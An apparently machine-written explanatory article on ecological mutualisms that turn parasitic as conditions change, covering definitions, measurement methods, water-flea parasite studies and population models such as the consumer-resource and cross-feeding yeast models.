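# Context-dependent mutualisms that turn parasitic when conditions change

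## What it means for a mutualism to turn parasitic

A mutualism is an interaction between two species in which each has higher fitness with the other than without it. Fitness means success in surviving and leaving offspring, though researchers often measure something simpler, such as growth or seed number. Bees and the flowers they pollinate form a mutualism, and so do people and the gut bacteria that help them digest food. Most land plants also form mutualisms, called mycorrhizas, with fungi in their roots that supply phosphorus and other minerals and take sugar in return.

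Many mutualisms help both partners only under certain conditions. If the soil grows richer, an enemy dies out, or a different partner moves in, the association may harm one side more than it helps. Ecologists then say that the mutualism has turned parasitic. The phrase is useful but a little loose, because it can describe quite different events, and distinguishing them requires tracking the benefits and harms to each partner.

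### Costs, benefits and the net effect

Mutualists exchange benefits rather than act altruistically. Typically one partner performs a service, such as carrying pollen, in return for a reward, such as nectar, that the other uses resources to make. Flowering milkweed can use up to 37 per cent of the sugars it produces to make nectar, according to a figure cited in *Conditional outcomes in mutualistic interactions* (Bronstein, 1994), which argues against giving any pair of species a single fixed label.

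A partner's net effect is the gain it brings minus the loss it causes. An interaction is a mutualism if both partners gain overall, a commensalism if one gains and the other has no net gain or loss, a parasitism if one gains and the other loses, and competition if both lose. Ecology textbooks set these out in a grid of plus, zero and minus signs. Bronstein objected that the same two species can belong in one square this year and another the next, and that their effects on each other can change greatly without changing sign. She preferred a continuum from strong benefit through zero to strong harm, and used "conditionality" for cases where current ecological conditions shift the gains and losses in a predictable way.

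Symbiosis here has its original meaning of two organisms living in close physical association, whatever the effect on either, though many people use the word to mean mutualism. The larger organism is the host and the smaller one is the symbiont. A symbiont can be essential to its host, deadly to it, or anything in between.

Two decades later, Hoeksema and Bruna (2015), in *Context-dependent outcomes of mutualistic interactions*, defined context dependence more strictly, as a change in the net outcome between a particular pair of species when the physical surroundings, the other species present, or the genes of the two partners vary. Both species must benefit in at least one context, which excludes ordinary parasites that merely vary in severity. The definition covers changes in the size of a benefit as well as shifts from benefit to harm, so a study can report a great deal of context dependence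 without having found any parasitism.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a plant gives its fungus sugar that could have supported 10 units of the plant's own growth. In poor soil, the phosphorus it receives in return adds 25 units of growth, so the net effect on the plant is 25 − 10 = +15. In rich soil, the phosphorus adds only 6 units, so the net effect is 6 − 10 = −4.

| Situation (illustrative) | Cost of sugar | Value of phosphorus | Net effect on the plant |
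|---|---|---|---|
| Poor soil | 10 | 25 | +15 |
| Middling soil | 10 | 14 | +4 |
| Rich soil | 10 | 6 | −4 |
| No fungus, any soil | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fungus may deliver exactly as much phosphorus in rich soil as in poor soil, but the delivery is worth less to the plant in rich soil because its own roots could have taken up most of that phosphorus anyway. The fungus still gains from the sugar it receives, but the plant now loses, so plus/plus has become plus/minus. The switch happens at the point where the phosphorus is worth exactly 10. Many real plants can limit the loss by reducing their fungal partners or shedding them altogether when phosphorus is added to the soil, which Bronstein took as a sign that the fungi do the plants more harm than good in those conditions.

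The zero in the last row stands for the plant's growth without the fungus in the same soil, which differs from soil to soil. Suppose the plant alone would grow to 20 units in poor soil and 60 in rich soil, and with the fungus it reaches 35 and 56. The fungus is a parasite in the rich soil because the plant grows less with it than without it, even though that plant is much bigger than the one in poor soil. A negative net effect therefore doesn't show whether an organism is doing well in absolute terms. *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model* (Grasso, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) makes nearly the same comparison in a computer simulation of the trade between plant and fungus. It classifies an exchange as mutualistic, parasitic or competitive by comparing each organism's fitness with what it would have been if neither had given the other anything.

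### Three routes to a shift

In the worked example, the same plant and fungus affect each other differently when the soil differs. This is the direct route, and a field study by Cushman and Whitham, described by Bronstein, shows that such a change can happen from one year to the next. In northern Arizona, ants guard treehoppers, small sap-sucking insects, and feed on the sugary fluid they excrete. When the researchers kept ants off some plants in 1985 and 1987, the average number of treehoppers per plant fell by 54 to 68 per cent. In 1986, excluding ants made no detectable difference. Ants were about as common as before, but a jumping spider that preys heavily on treehoppers was rare that year, so the ants had little to guard against. Even in 1985 and 1987, the ants helped only the soft-bodied young, which survived about 56 per cent better with them. The armoured, mobile adults did equally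 well with or without ants.

Neither partner evolved or was replaced between one summer and the next. This distinguishes the direct route, and it means the benefit can return as quickly as it disappeared. As far as the counts show, the treehoppers suffered no net harm in 1986. But Bronstein notes that under other conditions ants eat the sap-feeding insects they normally defend, which changes their effect on those insects from benefit to harm.

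A shift to parasitism can also happen when worse partners replace better ones. Suppose a second fungus takes the same 10 units of sugar but returns phosphorus worth only 8, even in poor soil. If it crowds out the first, the net benefit to plants there falls from +15 to −2, although neither fungus has changed its behaviour. Hoeksema and Bruna explicitly exclude such a swap from context dependence because the plant is now interacting with a different species. The exclusion makes sense for studying how a given pair interacts under given conditions. But the plant is worse off in either case, and an investigator who measures only its growth before and after may be unable to tell a swap from a direct change.

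The remaining route is evolution, in which the lineages stay in place but their inherited traits change. Legumes such as clover and beans house rhizobia, bacteria that fix nitrogen from the air (turn it into a form the plant can use) and receive sugar in return. Theory predicts that rhizobia may evolve to fix less nitrogen where fertilizer already supplies it, so a plant moved back to poor soil would have inferior partners. Hosts evolve too, for instance by becoming better or worse at telling good symbionts from bad ones.

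Replacement and evolution can happen at the same time. In *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown between legumes and rhizobia*, Bedwell, Lakis and colleagues (2026) found that each accounted for roughly half of the benefit that clover had lost after 33 years of nitrogen fertilizer. The distinction matters for recovery because removing the fertilizer would reverse a direct change at once, but a displaced partner would have to recolonise, and an evolved one would have to evolve back.

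### Smaller benefit, net harm and abandonment

Whatever the route, there are three possible results, which writers on the subject often confuse. The most common confusion is between a smaller benefit and a net harm. A plant whose net effect falls from +15 to +4 has lost most of the fungus's benefit, but it would still do worse without the fungus. It does better alone only when the net effect is below zero. The size of the decline therefore doesn't determine whether the relationship becomes parasitic. A fall from +2 to −2 ends in parasitism, while a fall from +15 to +4, nearly three times as large, does not.

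In abandonment, one partner goes back to living without the other, and the net effect of each on the other becomes zero because the interaction has stopped. The organism left behind may suffer badly, but from losing a service rather than from being exploited. A plant in poor soil loses 15 units when the fungus is removed, whereas a plant in rich soil gains 4. *Mutualism breakdown underpins evolutionary rescue in an obligate cross-feeding bacterial consortium* describes an experiment that stressed bacteria that depended on each other for amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. It concludes that becoming self-sufficient may be the best way to survive when a partnership holds back both sides' adaptation. The mutualism ended without either side becoming a parasite, and over evolutionary time this may well be a more common ending than parasitism.

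The review *Mutualisms in a changing world* (2010) divides the breakdown of mutualism into shifts to antagonism, switches to new partners, and abandonment. It reasonably leaves out cases where the benefit only shrinks, since a weakened mutualism is still a mutualism. Switching is a mixed case because the species that switches may do as well as before or better, while its former partner is effectively abandoned.

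### What holds an exchange together

Although each side gains by giving less, mutualisms last partly because hosts can impose sanctions, which reduce the rewards to a partner that serves them badly. A plant, for example, may send less sugar to a root nodule that yields little nitrogen. This is a physiological response and requires no intention. Control over rewards also matters in rich soil. Hoeksema and Bruna point out that a legume able to limit its rhizobia should form fewer nodules when nitrogen is plentiful. They say legumes often lack this control, in which case the rhizobia can become parasitic.

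Partner choice means selecting or leaving partners according to the service they offer. Most pollinators will desert a plant species once they discover more or better nectar elsewhere. Jäger, Schurr and Allhoff (2025), in *From friend to foe and back*, use the wider term "discrimination" for mechanisms that make an organism interact more with its more cooperative partners, and they model how that ability evolves together with the service those partners provide. Many biologists have thought partner choice essential to the trade between plants and fungi. The model by Grasso and colleagues casts some doubt on this, because stable mutualism evolved without partner choice in 66 per cent of the 231 combinations of nutrient uptake that they tried. The model is deliberately simple, with one plant and one fungus trading two resources, but it suggests that mutual gain can sometimes be enough to sustain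 an exchange.

Transmission mode is the way a symbiont reaches its next host. A vertically transmitted symbiont passes from parent to offspring, so it prospers only if its host reproduces, and harming the host usually harms the symbiont too. A horizontally transmitted symbiont comes from the environment or an unrelated host, so the partners' interests can conflict more easily. This tendency has large exceptions. Plants pick up their mycorrhizal fungi from the soil in every generation, yet that partnership has lasted more than 400 million years, and some inherited bacteria harm their hosts by distorting the hosts' reproduction.

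### Cheating

A partner that harms its host is not necessarily a cheater. *Cheaters must prosper* (Jones, Friesen and colleagues, 2015) found that biologists had used the word in many ways, most of which covered only one side of the exchange. Under the paper's own definition, as Maren Friesen explained it to MSUToday, Michigan State University's news site, a cheater must behave in a way that raises its own fitness above the average for its population and lowers its partner's fitness below the average for the partner's population.

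Both comparisons are with neighbours, whereas the definition of parasitism compares life with a partner to life without one, so cheating and parasitism can occur separately. A fungus in poor soil might hold back some phosphorus and deliver only 18 units, leaving its plant at +8 while neighbouring plants are at +15. If the fungus also outbreeds its rivals by doing so, it is a cheater, but its plant is still better off than it would be without a fungus. In rich soil, every plant may be at −4 even though every fungus behaves as it always has, which is parasitism without cheating. A fungus that delivers little because it is feeble, and also breeds poorly, is a bad partner but not a cheater.

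When the team reviewed dozens of studies of well-known mutualisms, they found plenty of low-quality partners but very little fitness data showing that any of them met both conditions. Friesen said that cheating might still be widespread, but that earlier work had not proved it. A search for cheaters will miss every mutualism that turned parasitic because circumstances changed while the partners' behavior stayed the same.

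### Dependence

A partner is obligate if it cannot survive or reproduce without the other, and facultative if it can. Bronstein predicted that outcomes would vary more in facultative mutualisms, because selection should have given obligate partners traits that protect the association from environmental change, but this had not yet been tested. Dependence can also change with conditions. MIT News reported an experiment in which two microbial strains needed each other to survive when nutrients were scarce. With more nutrients, each could live alone but did better with the other. With more still, one strain thrived while the other's population plummeted. At the highest concentrations, the strains only competed, and sometimes one died out.

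Dependence also makes a partner's net effect harder to assess. An organism that cannot live alone has a fitness of zero without its partner, so by the strict definition no partner can have a negative net effect on it, however little it gives back. For such an organism, it is more informative to compare the current terms of exchange with past terms, or with those another partner would offer. Often one partner depends on the other more than the reverse. The most widespread group of mycorrhizal fungi gets all its carbon from plants, while a plant in fertilized soil may no longer need the fungus.

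People also trade with AI systems and their owners, supplying labour, data, money and consent in return for services. The biology raises the question of what happens to this exchange when one side no longer needs what the other contributes.

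## How researchers measure whether a partner helps or harms

Researchers usually measure a partner's net effect by comparing hosts kept with the partner to hosts kept without it, in otherwise identical conditions. To learn whether the effect depends on those conditions, they repeat the comparison in at least one other setting, such as richer soil or warmer water.

### The basic experiment

The simplest experiment has four groups. Researchers first obtain hosts free of the partner, for instance by growing seeds in sterilised soil, treating animals with antibiotics or keeping ants off a branch. They give the partner to a randomly chosen half of the hosts, and give the rest a sham treatment that is identical except that it lacks the partner. They then split each half between two conditions, such as cool and warm, and later measure every host. Statisticians call this a factorial design because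 it combines each state of one factor (partner present or absent) with each state of another (cool or warm).

A common way to express the result is the log response ratio:

log response ratio = ln(host with partner / host without partner)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A positive value means the partner helped, a negative value means it did harm, and zero means it made no difference.

| Condition (illustrative) | Without partner | With partner | Log response ratio |
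|---|---|---|---|
| Cool | 10 g | 12 g | +0.18 |
| Warm | 10 g | 8 g | −0.22 |

Both hosts ended up 2 g from the control, but the two values differ in size because the logarithm measures proportional change. A host that shrinks from 10 g to 8 g would have to grow by a quarter to recover, and a gain of a quarter, from 10 g to 12.5 g, gives +0.22, the same size as the loss. Doubling and halving likewise give +0.69 and −0.69. The ratio also has no units, so reviewers use it to pool estimates across species, even when one experiment counts eggs and another weighs leaves.

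To test for context dependence, researchers check whether the partner's effect differs between two conditions by more than chance would explain, a difference statisticians call an interaction. An interaction alone doesn't establish parasitism, since a fall from +0.40 to +0.10 would also produce one even though the effect is still positive. To claim a change of sign, researchers need an estimate reliably above zero in one condition and reliably below zero in the other. A statistically significant effect in only one condition doesn't establish that the effects differ, because the other estimate may only be less precise.

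The choice of scale matters too. If a partner raises growth from 10 g to 12 g in poor soil and from 100 g to 120 g in rich soil, its effect is the same in both soils as a ratio but ten times larger in rich soil when measured in grams. Two researchers using different scales could therefore disagree about whether the benefit depends on the soil. They would still agree about whether the partner switched from helping to harming, because that change appears on both scales.

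### What can mislead

Few researchers can follow an organism through its whole life and count its surviving offspring, so most measure growth, survival or seed weight instead. Pringle (2016), in *Orienting the Interaction Compass*, warned that a partner often has opposite effects on these measures. She cites work on a fungus that lowers the survival of its host plants but increases the growth of the plant population, so researchers who recorded only survival would call it a parasite.

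Measuring only the service a partner provides can also mislead. In North American grassland, fungi supply grasses with whichever of phosphorus and nitrogen is scarcer, but Pringle notes that the grasses gain weight from the partnership only where phosphorus is scarce. In nitrogen-poor soil, the grasses seem to lose more to the fungi than they gain from the extra nitrogen. Short trials can mislead too, because a host may give its partner resources every week but benefit only when a drought or an enemy arrives.

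An experiment that measures only the host can't distinguish parasitism from competition, because it doesn't show whether the symbiont gains. Six and Klepzig (2021), in *Context Dependency in Bark Beetle-Fungus Mutualisms Revisited*, therefore argue that researchers must track costs and benefits to both partners as conditions vary. They add that few researchers have run explicit tests outside four well-studied groups: mycorrhizas, legumes with rhizobia, ants with plants, and pollinators.

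Obligate partnerships are harder to measure because the control, a host without its partner, dies. Six and Klepzig describe a stinkbug that needs a bacterium to reach adulthood. Without the bacterium its fitness is zero, so the log response ratio, which divides by that fitness, is undefined. Researchers can still compare stinkbugs that all carry the bacterium but feed on different plant species, which alter the insects' growth through their effect on the bacterium.

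Sometimes the partner-free control survives under only some of the conditions tested. The two microbial strains mentioned earlier were yeasts, each engineered to be unable to make an amino acid that the other overproduced. When both amino acids were scarce, neither strain could survive alone, so there was no partner-free population to measure.

### A gut parasite of water fleas

Work on one parasite shows how much a partner's measured effect can depend on the method. *Daphnia dentifera* is a water flea, a small transparent crustacean common in lakes of the midwestern United States. A microsporidian, a single-celled relative of the fungi, lives inside its gut cells and takes energy from them. Rogalski, Stewart Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Context dependent host-symbiont interactions*, expected the microsporidian to behave as a parasite but noticed that infected fleas sometimes carried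 more eggs than uninfected ones.

They sampled four Michigan lakes in 2016 and six Indiana lakes in 2017, from summer into autumn. For each lake and date, they divided the average number of eggs in infected females by the average in uninfected females and subtracted 1. A score of +0.8 means infected females had 80 per cent more eggs, which is a log response ratio of +0.59. They then related the scores to two naturally varying conditions, food supply and the prevalence of three much deadlier parasites thought to enter the body through the gut wall.

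In Indiana, one of the three, the fungus *Metschnikowia bicuspidata* was common, and at its peak it infected 15 to 94 per cent of fleas, depending on the lake. Fleas with the microsporidian had about as many eggs as uninfected fleas when the fungus was rare, and about 80 per cent more when it was most common. In Michigan, the fungus never infected more than 1.3 per cent of fleas. Fleas with the microsporidian there had fewer eggs than uninfected fleas when food was scarce, similar numbers when it was more plentiful, and more only at the highest food levels, which all occurred in one lake. In Indiana, by contrast, their advantage shrank as food increased. The team could not fully explain this difference.

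A laboratory test suggested how the microsporidian might protect its host. The team exposed 1,728 fleas from the Indiana lakes to fungal spores for a day. Of these, 647 already carried the microsporidian. Spores that attacked the gut wall were much less likely to pierce it in fleas with the microsporidian.

The researchers did not choose which fleas were infected, because they had not yet managed to transmit the microsporidian in the laboratory. Fleas born with tougher guts might both resist the fungus and be more likely to carry the microsporidian. Rogalski and colleagues report unpublished comparisons within single genotypes that count against this explanation. Egg counts on a given day are also a poor substitute for counts of lifetime offspring.

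The food measure had a subtler flaw, because the team used the egg count of uninfected fleas both as an index of food and as the denominator of their fecundity ratio. A count that was high by chance made food look plentiful and lowered the ratio, so a downward slope could appear without any biological effect. To check, they shuffled the data 10,000 times and calculated the slope each time. The real Michigan slope was positive, and no shuffle of the Michigan data produced a positive slope, so the artefact cannot account for that result. The Indiana slope was negative, as the artefact would predict, so it deserves less trust, although a direct comparison of egg counts agreed with it.

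Later, in *Phylogeny, morphology, virulence, ecology, and host range of Ordospora pajunii*, Dziuba, McIntire and colleagues (2024) identified the microsporidian as *Ordospora pajunii* and used controlled infections to measure its effect when no other parasite was present. They gave 210 fleas from seven genotypes either a dose of spores at one of two ages or a placebo made from crushed uninfected fleas, then counted each flea's offspring until it died. Depending on the genotype, anywhere from none to all of the exposed fleas became infected. No genotype clearly benefited, and only one, called S, did clearly worse than its controls, with fewer offspring and a shorter life after early exposure.

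To test directly for protection against the fungus, Dziuba, McIntire and colleagues (2024) gave half of 120 genotype S fleas the microsporidian on day 3 and the other half a placebo (*Microsporidian coinfection reduces fitness of a fungal pathogen*). Half of each group had plentiful food and half had one-twentieth as much. On day 20, all the surviving fleas received the fungus.

Two days later, fleas that had received the microsporidian had an average of 3.85 fungal spores attacking their guts, against 5.66 in the others, and the researchers would have reported a benefit if they had stopped there. But those fleas then began to die at a higher rate than fleas given only the fungus. Their risk of death was nearly 4 times as high when food was plentiful and about 27 times as high when it was scarce, though the second figure is very uncertain (the plausible range is 7 to 97). They also left fewer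 offspring over their lives, a difference that began to show only at the fifth clutch.

The experiment had no group with the microsporidian alone, so it can't show by itself whether the fungus changes the sign of the microsporidian's effect. Comparison with the earlier trial suggests that the fungus made the microsporidian more harmful to genotype S, the reverse of the field pattern. However, genotype S is highly susceptible to both parasites, and hardier fleas might fare differently. The team also excluded two fleas from its survival and reproduction analyses. These fleas had received both parasites but escaped fungal infection, and they lived for 57 and 73 days. Their outcomes are consistent with protection by the microsporidian, but two animals are weak evidence. For now, the claim that this parasite becomes a mutualist rests on a field correlation with a plausible mechanism, and the first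 controlled test did not confirm it for individual fleas.

The effect on the population may differ. Fleas with both parasites died so quickly that the fungus produced very few mature spores, and Dziuba and colleagues speculate that this could shrink or prevent its outbreaks. In two Michigan lakes, the fungus peaked six to eight weeks after the microsporidian, which fits this idea but doesn't prove it. In *Symbiont virulence is a poor predictor of impacts on host population dynamics*, Huerta, Selter and colleagues have since tracked whole populations of fleas exposed to these symbionts and reached the conclusion in the title. Biologists traditionally define mutualism by its effect on individuals, however, so by that definition a symbiont that kills its host early is a parasite even if the host's neighbours benefit.

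### Comparing the same two species

Researchers would want to know that fleas in the Michigan and Indiana lakes carried the same symbiont before attributing the difference between the lakes to food or enemies. Dziuba and colleagues compared two stretches of DNA across infected fleas from different lakes and found no variation, but those fleas came from Michigan.

Bark beetles breed in conifers with the help of fungi, and one beetle species may associate with several. Some of these fungi are mutualists, while others only exploit the beetle. If a researcher treats them all as "the fungi", the beetle may seem to gain from its partner in one forest and lose in another because the mixture differs. For this reason, Six and Klepzig, following Hoeksema and Bruna, do not count a change of partner as context dependence in their bark beetle review. They assess each beetle–fungus pair separately and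 count any other fungi present as part of that pair's surroundings.

Applying this rule, Six and Klepzig found no evidence that any bark beetle mutualism changes sign. The benefits vary in size but remain benefits, partly because many are by-products of what the partner does anyway, so providing them places no extra burden on the partner that could outweigh the return. The most likely exceptions are fungi that the beetles acquire horizontally and can live without. Six and Klepzig also suggest that biologists in general seldom see changes of sign because a partnership that turns harmful tends to break up, or its lineage dies out, soon afterwards. If so, a survey of living partnerships will undercount the ones that failed.

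### One axis or three

A log response ratio places a partnership on a single axis from harm to benefit. In the preprint *A new conceptual framework for host-microbe symbiosis*, Khadempour argues for adding two more axes. Partner fidelity runs from obligate pairs to chance encounters, and transmission mode runs from strict inheritance, through contact between hosts, to acquisition from the environment. The three axes form a cube in which each symbiosis occupies a cloud, and the cloud is larger when the relationship varies more with context.

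On a graph with axes for benefit, dependence and how the host acquires its partner, aphids and the bacteria they pass to their embryos would occupy almost a single point in one corner. A legume and its rhizobia would form a flat disc, because benefit and dependence both vary with soil nitrogen while the plant always acquires the bacteria from its surroundings. Khadempour argues that even the label "facultative" depends on context, since a legume in soil with no nitrogen could not survive without its bacteria. Some partnerships would form two separate clouds of points. For example, a mutation at a single place in its genome can turn the plant fungus *Colletotrichum magna* from a pathogen into a mutualist, with no neutral stage between.

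The argument for the extra axes is that two symbionts can have the same net effect today but very different prospects if hosts inherit one and pick up the other from the soil. Six and Klepzig likewise treat dependence and transmission as major influences on whether a partnership can switch between benefit and harm.

But the net effect can be defined without including its causes. A researcher can establish that a partner has become harmful without knowing how it reached the host. Khadempour expects the axes to be correlated, with obligate mutualists tending to be inherited and parasites tending to spread in other ways. Testing this would require scoring each axis independently. She acknowledges that no standard scoring method exists yet, and the positions in her cubes are hypothetical.

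The cube also simplifies fitness, the one axis that everyone accepts. This axis runs from mutualism through commensalism to parasitism and has no place for competition, which the cross-feeding yeasts reached when amino acids were abundant. Pringle instead plots the effect on each partner separately, as directions on a compass, so competition has its own place. Those two measurements are enough to decide whether a mutualism has turned parasitic. Dependence and transmission help predict which partnerships are likely to turn.

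## Mathematical models of exchanges that change sign

The oldest population model of mutualism cannot describe a partnership that turns harmful. In 1935, Gause and Witt took the standard equations for two competing species and replaced the minus signs with plus signs, so that each species gains in proportion to the other's numbers, at a fixed positive rate. As Hale and Valdovinos (2021) recount in *Ecological theory of mutualism*, strong benefits of this kind make both populations grow forever. Theorists therefore capped the benefit and later added the costs of taking part. In a model with both benefits and costs, the net effect can change sign.

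A mathematical model can show that a mechanism is sufficient to turn a mutualism into parasitism, provided the model's assumptions hold. It can't show how often this happens in nature, because the modeller chooses the equations and usually many of the numbers. Several different mechanisms are sufficient, so researchers who see a reversal in the field can't identify its cause from the reversal alone.

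### Too many partners

In a consumer–resource model, a population's growth depends on what it consumes and on what others consume from it. Ecologists had long used such models for predators and competitors when Holland and DeAngelis (2010), in *A consumer–resource approach to the density-dependent population dynamics of mutualism*, applied them to mutualists. In a mycorrhiza, for example, the fungus consumes the plant's sugar and the plant consumes the fungus's phosphorus, so each is both a consumer and a resource. For two such species the equations are:

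dM₁/dt = M₁ [ r₁ + c₁a₁₂M₂/(h₂ + M₂) − q₁b₁M₂/(e₁ + M₁) − d₁M₁ ]

dM₂/dt = M₂ [ r₂ + c₂a₂₁M₁/(h₁ + M₁) − q₂b₂M₁/(e₂ + M₂) − d₂M₂ ]

The left side is the rate at which each population changes. The terms in brackets are its growth without the partner, the benefit from the partner, the cost of supplying the partner, and the effect of its own crowding. Holland and DeAngelis used the values below for two species that can each live alone.

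| Symbol | Meaning | Value for both species |
|---|---|---|
| M | Population density | Varies |
| r | Growth rate without the partner, when uncrowded | 0.3 |
| a | Most that an individual can take in from the partner species | 0.6 |
| h | Density of the partner species at which intake reaches half that maximum | 0.3 |
| b | Most that one partner individual can remove | 0.2 |
| e | Density of the supplying species at which removal reaches half that maximum | 0.3 |
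| c | Growth gained per unit taken in | 1 |
| q | Growth lost per unit supplied | 1 |
| d | Slowing of growth by the species' own crowding | 0.01 |

The benefit term levels off because an individual can use only so much of what its partners supply. The cost term keeps rising because every extra partner takes its own share. If species 1 has a density of 10, a partner density of 10 adds 0.58 to its growth rate and subtracts 0.19. At a partner density of 50, the benefit is only 0.60 and the cost is 0.97. The two terms are equal when M₂ = 0.6 + 3M₁, so with these values a partner does net harm once it is roughly three times as dense as the species supplying it, even if soil and climate stay the same.

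The outcome depends on the starting densities. Either species alone settles at a density of 30, and from most starting points the two together settle at about 70 each. But if species 1 starts at 5 and species 2 at 60, species 2 grows for a while as species 1 collapses. Once species 1 is extinct, species 2 falls back to 30, less than half the density it could have reached if both had survived. An obligate exploiter would die out too. Hale and Valdovinos point out that parasitism in this model mostly ends in collapse rather than lasting exploitation.

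Pollinators and seed dispersers supply a service instead of a resource, so Holland and DeAngelis leave the loss from supplying a resource out of the animal's equation. In the resulting model, only the animal can overexploit its partner. Holland and DeAngelis doubt that animals overexploit plants as much as the equations allow, because growing numbers of fruit-eating animals are unlikely to ever drive a plant population extinct.

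The exaggeration may come partly from a shortcut that *Numerical responses in resource-based mutualisms* (2013) criticises. The equations use the abundance of each species in place of the nectar, sugar or phosphorus it supplies, but a bee that drains a flower leaves the plant alive to make more nectar. The general shape of the argument depends less on this shortcut. In an earlier paper with Bronstein, *Population dynamics and mutualism* (2002), Holland and DeAngelis had already argued that a partner's net effect probably either levels off or rises and then falls as the partner becomes more common. The effect becomes negative if it falls far enough.

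### Richer soil

Neuhauser and Fargione (2004), in *A mutualism–parasitism continuum model and its application to plant–mycorrhizae interactions*, started from the equations for a host and its parasite and gave the parasite a way to help:

dH/dt = rH(1 − H/(K + γP)) − aHP

dP/dt = bHP − dP(1 + eP)

Here H is the density of the host and P that of the symbiont, and the other letters have new meanings. Without the symbiont, the host grows at rate r until it reaches its carrying capacity K, the density its surroundings can support. Each unit of symbiont raises the carrying capacity above K by γ but also removes hosts at rate a. The symbiont grows at rate b on the hosts it exploits and dies at rate d, and e measures how much crowding adds to its deaths. Fertile soil supports more plants, so Neuhauser and Fargione represent a gradient of fertility by increasing K and keeping the other parameters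 fixed.

The table gives a worked example using invented values (r = 1, a = 0.1, γ = 5, b = 0.2, d = 1, e = 1).

| Soil (illustrative) | Plants without fungus (K) | Plants with fungus | Fungus | Effect of adding a little more fungus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 10 | 16.6 | 2.3 | Plants grow faster |
| Middling | 20 | 24.2 | 3.8 | Plants grow more slowly |
| Rich | 40 | 31.4 | 5.3 | Plants grow more slowly |

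The fungus has the same properties in all three soils. Each unit of it always raises the ceiling by 5, but the harm it does grows with the density of the plants it feeds on, and rich soil supports more plants. The plants do better with the fungus only if P is below r/a − K/γ. As K rises, this limit falls while the fungus becomes more abundant. Above K = γr/a, which is 50 in this example, any amount of fungus does net harm.

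The two tests of mutualism that Neuhauser and Fargione describe give different results in the middle row. In a long-term comparison, researchers grow the host with and without its symbiont until the populations settle. In a pulse experiment, they add symbionts to host and symbiont populations that have already settled and see whether the host's growth speeds up or slows down. In moderately fertile soil, the plants are denser than they would be alone, so the long-term comparison suggests mutualism. But they would be denser still with slightly less fungus, so the pulse experiment suggests parasitism. The pulse result always reverses at a lower fertility than the long-term result does. Only the long-term comparison matches the earlier definition of parasitism.

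Neuhauser and Fargione also found that a harmful fungus can replace a helpful one as soil fertility rises. They added a second fungus that takes sugar from the plant and gives nothing back, and assumed that it grows more slowly than the helpful fungus. They call it a cheater, though it need not meet the stricter fitness conditions described earlier. When plants are scarce, the cheater can barely sustain itself. As plants become abundant, its slower growth matters less, so it can invade under a wider range of conditions and is harder for the helpful fungus to displace. This result depends on the assumption that the cheater grows more slowly, but one might expect it to grow faster because it uses no resources to help the plant.

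Rising soil fertility can therefore make the partnership harmful to the plant, both directly and through a change of partner. But the plant in the model cannot reduce its fungi, so the model probably overestimates the harm in rich soil.

### A laboratory test with yeast

Hoek, Axelrod and colleagues (2016), in *Resource Availability Modulates the Cooperative and Competitive Nature of a Microbial Cross-Feeding Mutualism*, compared a model directly with an experiment. They used the engineered yeasts mentioned earlier, which trade the amino acids tryptophan and leucine. If X is the density of the tryptophan-needing strain and Y that of the leucine-needing strain, their model is:

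dX/dt = X × (Y + A)/(Y + A + 0.12) × (1 − X − Y) − 0.5X

dY/dt = 0.925Y × (2X + A)/(2X + A + 0.12) × (1 − X − Y) − 0.5Y

A is the amount of both amino acids that the researchers add. The first fraction in each line is the strain's supply of the amino acid it cannot make, which comes from both its partner and the added nutrients. The next bracket is the room left in the culture, where the two strains compete for everything else they need. The last term is the loss from diluting the culture. The 0.925 reflects the slower growth of the leucine-needing strain, and the 2 reflects its partner's larger contribution to the exchange.

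A partner therefore supplies food but also takes up room, and whether it helps or harms the other strain depends on A. Suppose strain X is rare and Y fills a fifth of the available room. When A is 0.1, X shrinks at a rate of 0.05 alone but grows at 0.07 with Y. When A is 0.9, X grows at 0.38 alone but at only 0.22 with Y. Y takes up the same room in both cases, but its amino acid adds little to X's growth when the culture already contains plenty.

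In the experiment, Hoek and colleagues grew the strains together and separately and diluted every culture tenfold each day, so a population had to divide about 3.3 times a day to survive. They always added eight times as much leucine as tryptophan. The mutualism was obligate at 1 micromolar tryptophan and 8 micromolar leucine, and facultative at 8 micromolar tryptophan and 64 micromolar leucine. At 32 micromolar tryptophan and 256 micromolar leucine, the tryptophan-needing strain settled at a lower density than it reached alone, while the other strain was hardly affected.

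They then tested a finer range of concentrations, from no added amino acids to 200 and 1,600 micromolar. At the lowest concentration, both strains died out. Higher concentrations produced the sequence described earlier, with parasitism falling between mutualism and competition, as the model had predicted. The model was not entirely independent of the data, because the researchers had based its growth rates and the size of each strain's contribution on earlier measurements. It also failed to predict that the leucine-needing strain would be the more abundant when each grew alone in rich medium.

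The model also predicted that near extinction in poor medium, the ratio of the two strains would settle quickly and the total population slowly. Near the loss of one strain in rich medium, it predicted the reverse. Cultures started from 48 combinations of size and ratio followed both patterns. These patterns could help researchers judge the state of a partnership when they can't grow each partner alone.

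The yeast experiment is unusually good evidence that changing the supply of a traded resource can change the sign of an interaction, because nothing else differed between the cultures. But the strains are nearly identical genetically and compete for almost everything. When Hoek and colleagues reduced this competition in the model, mutualism occurred under a wider range of conditions and some of the other outcomes disappeared. A plant and a fungus compete far less than two yeasts do, so the full sequence of outcomes may be uncommon outside the laboratory. The study also left out evolution, but in the model a mutant that produced neither amino acid could invade when nutrients were plentiful.

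### Guests that keep out raiders

A partner can also become helpful because a worse enemy is nearby. In Panama, small guest ants (*Megalomyrmex symmetochus*) move into the nests of a fungus-farming ant (*Sericomyrmex amabilis*) and live there for years, eating the hosts' young and fungus. The guests also have chemical weapons that repel raider ants (*Gnamptogenys hartmani*), which can destroy a colony. *Context-dependent coexistence of social parasites* (Sarkar, Bringhurst and colleagues, 2026) models when this protection outweighs the harm.

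Sarkar and colleagues model the proportion of nest sites that are empty, occupied by hosts alone, shared with guests, or taken by raiders. Guests and raiders can enter only nests where the hosts are alone. New guests come from nests that already have guests, whereas raiders also arrive from a reservoir of other host species. They then compare the average lifespan of a host colony in landscapes with and without guests.

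With one set of their values, an undisturbed host colony lasts about 17 time units on average, where one unit is the time a colony takes to found another when empty sites are plentiful. A colony that has just acquired guests lasts another 10 units on average, and a raided colony lasts only 1.3 at a raider death rate of 0.75. Guests therefore shorten a colony's life if raiders would never have found it, but can lengthen it if raiders would soon have arrived.

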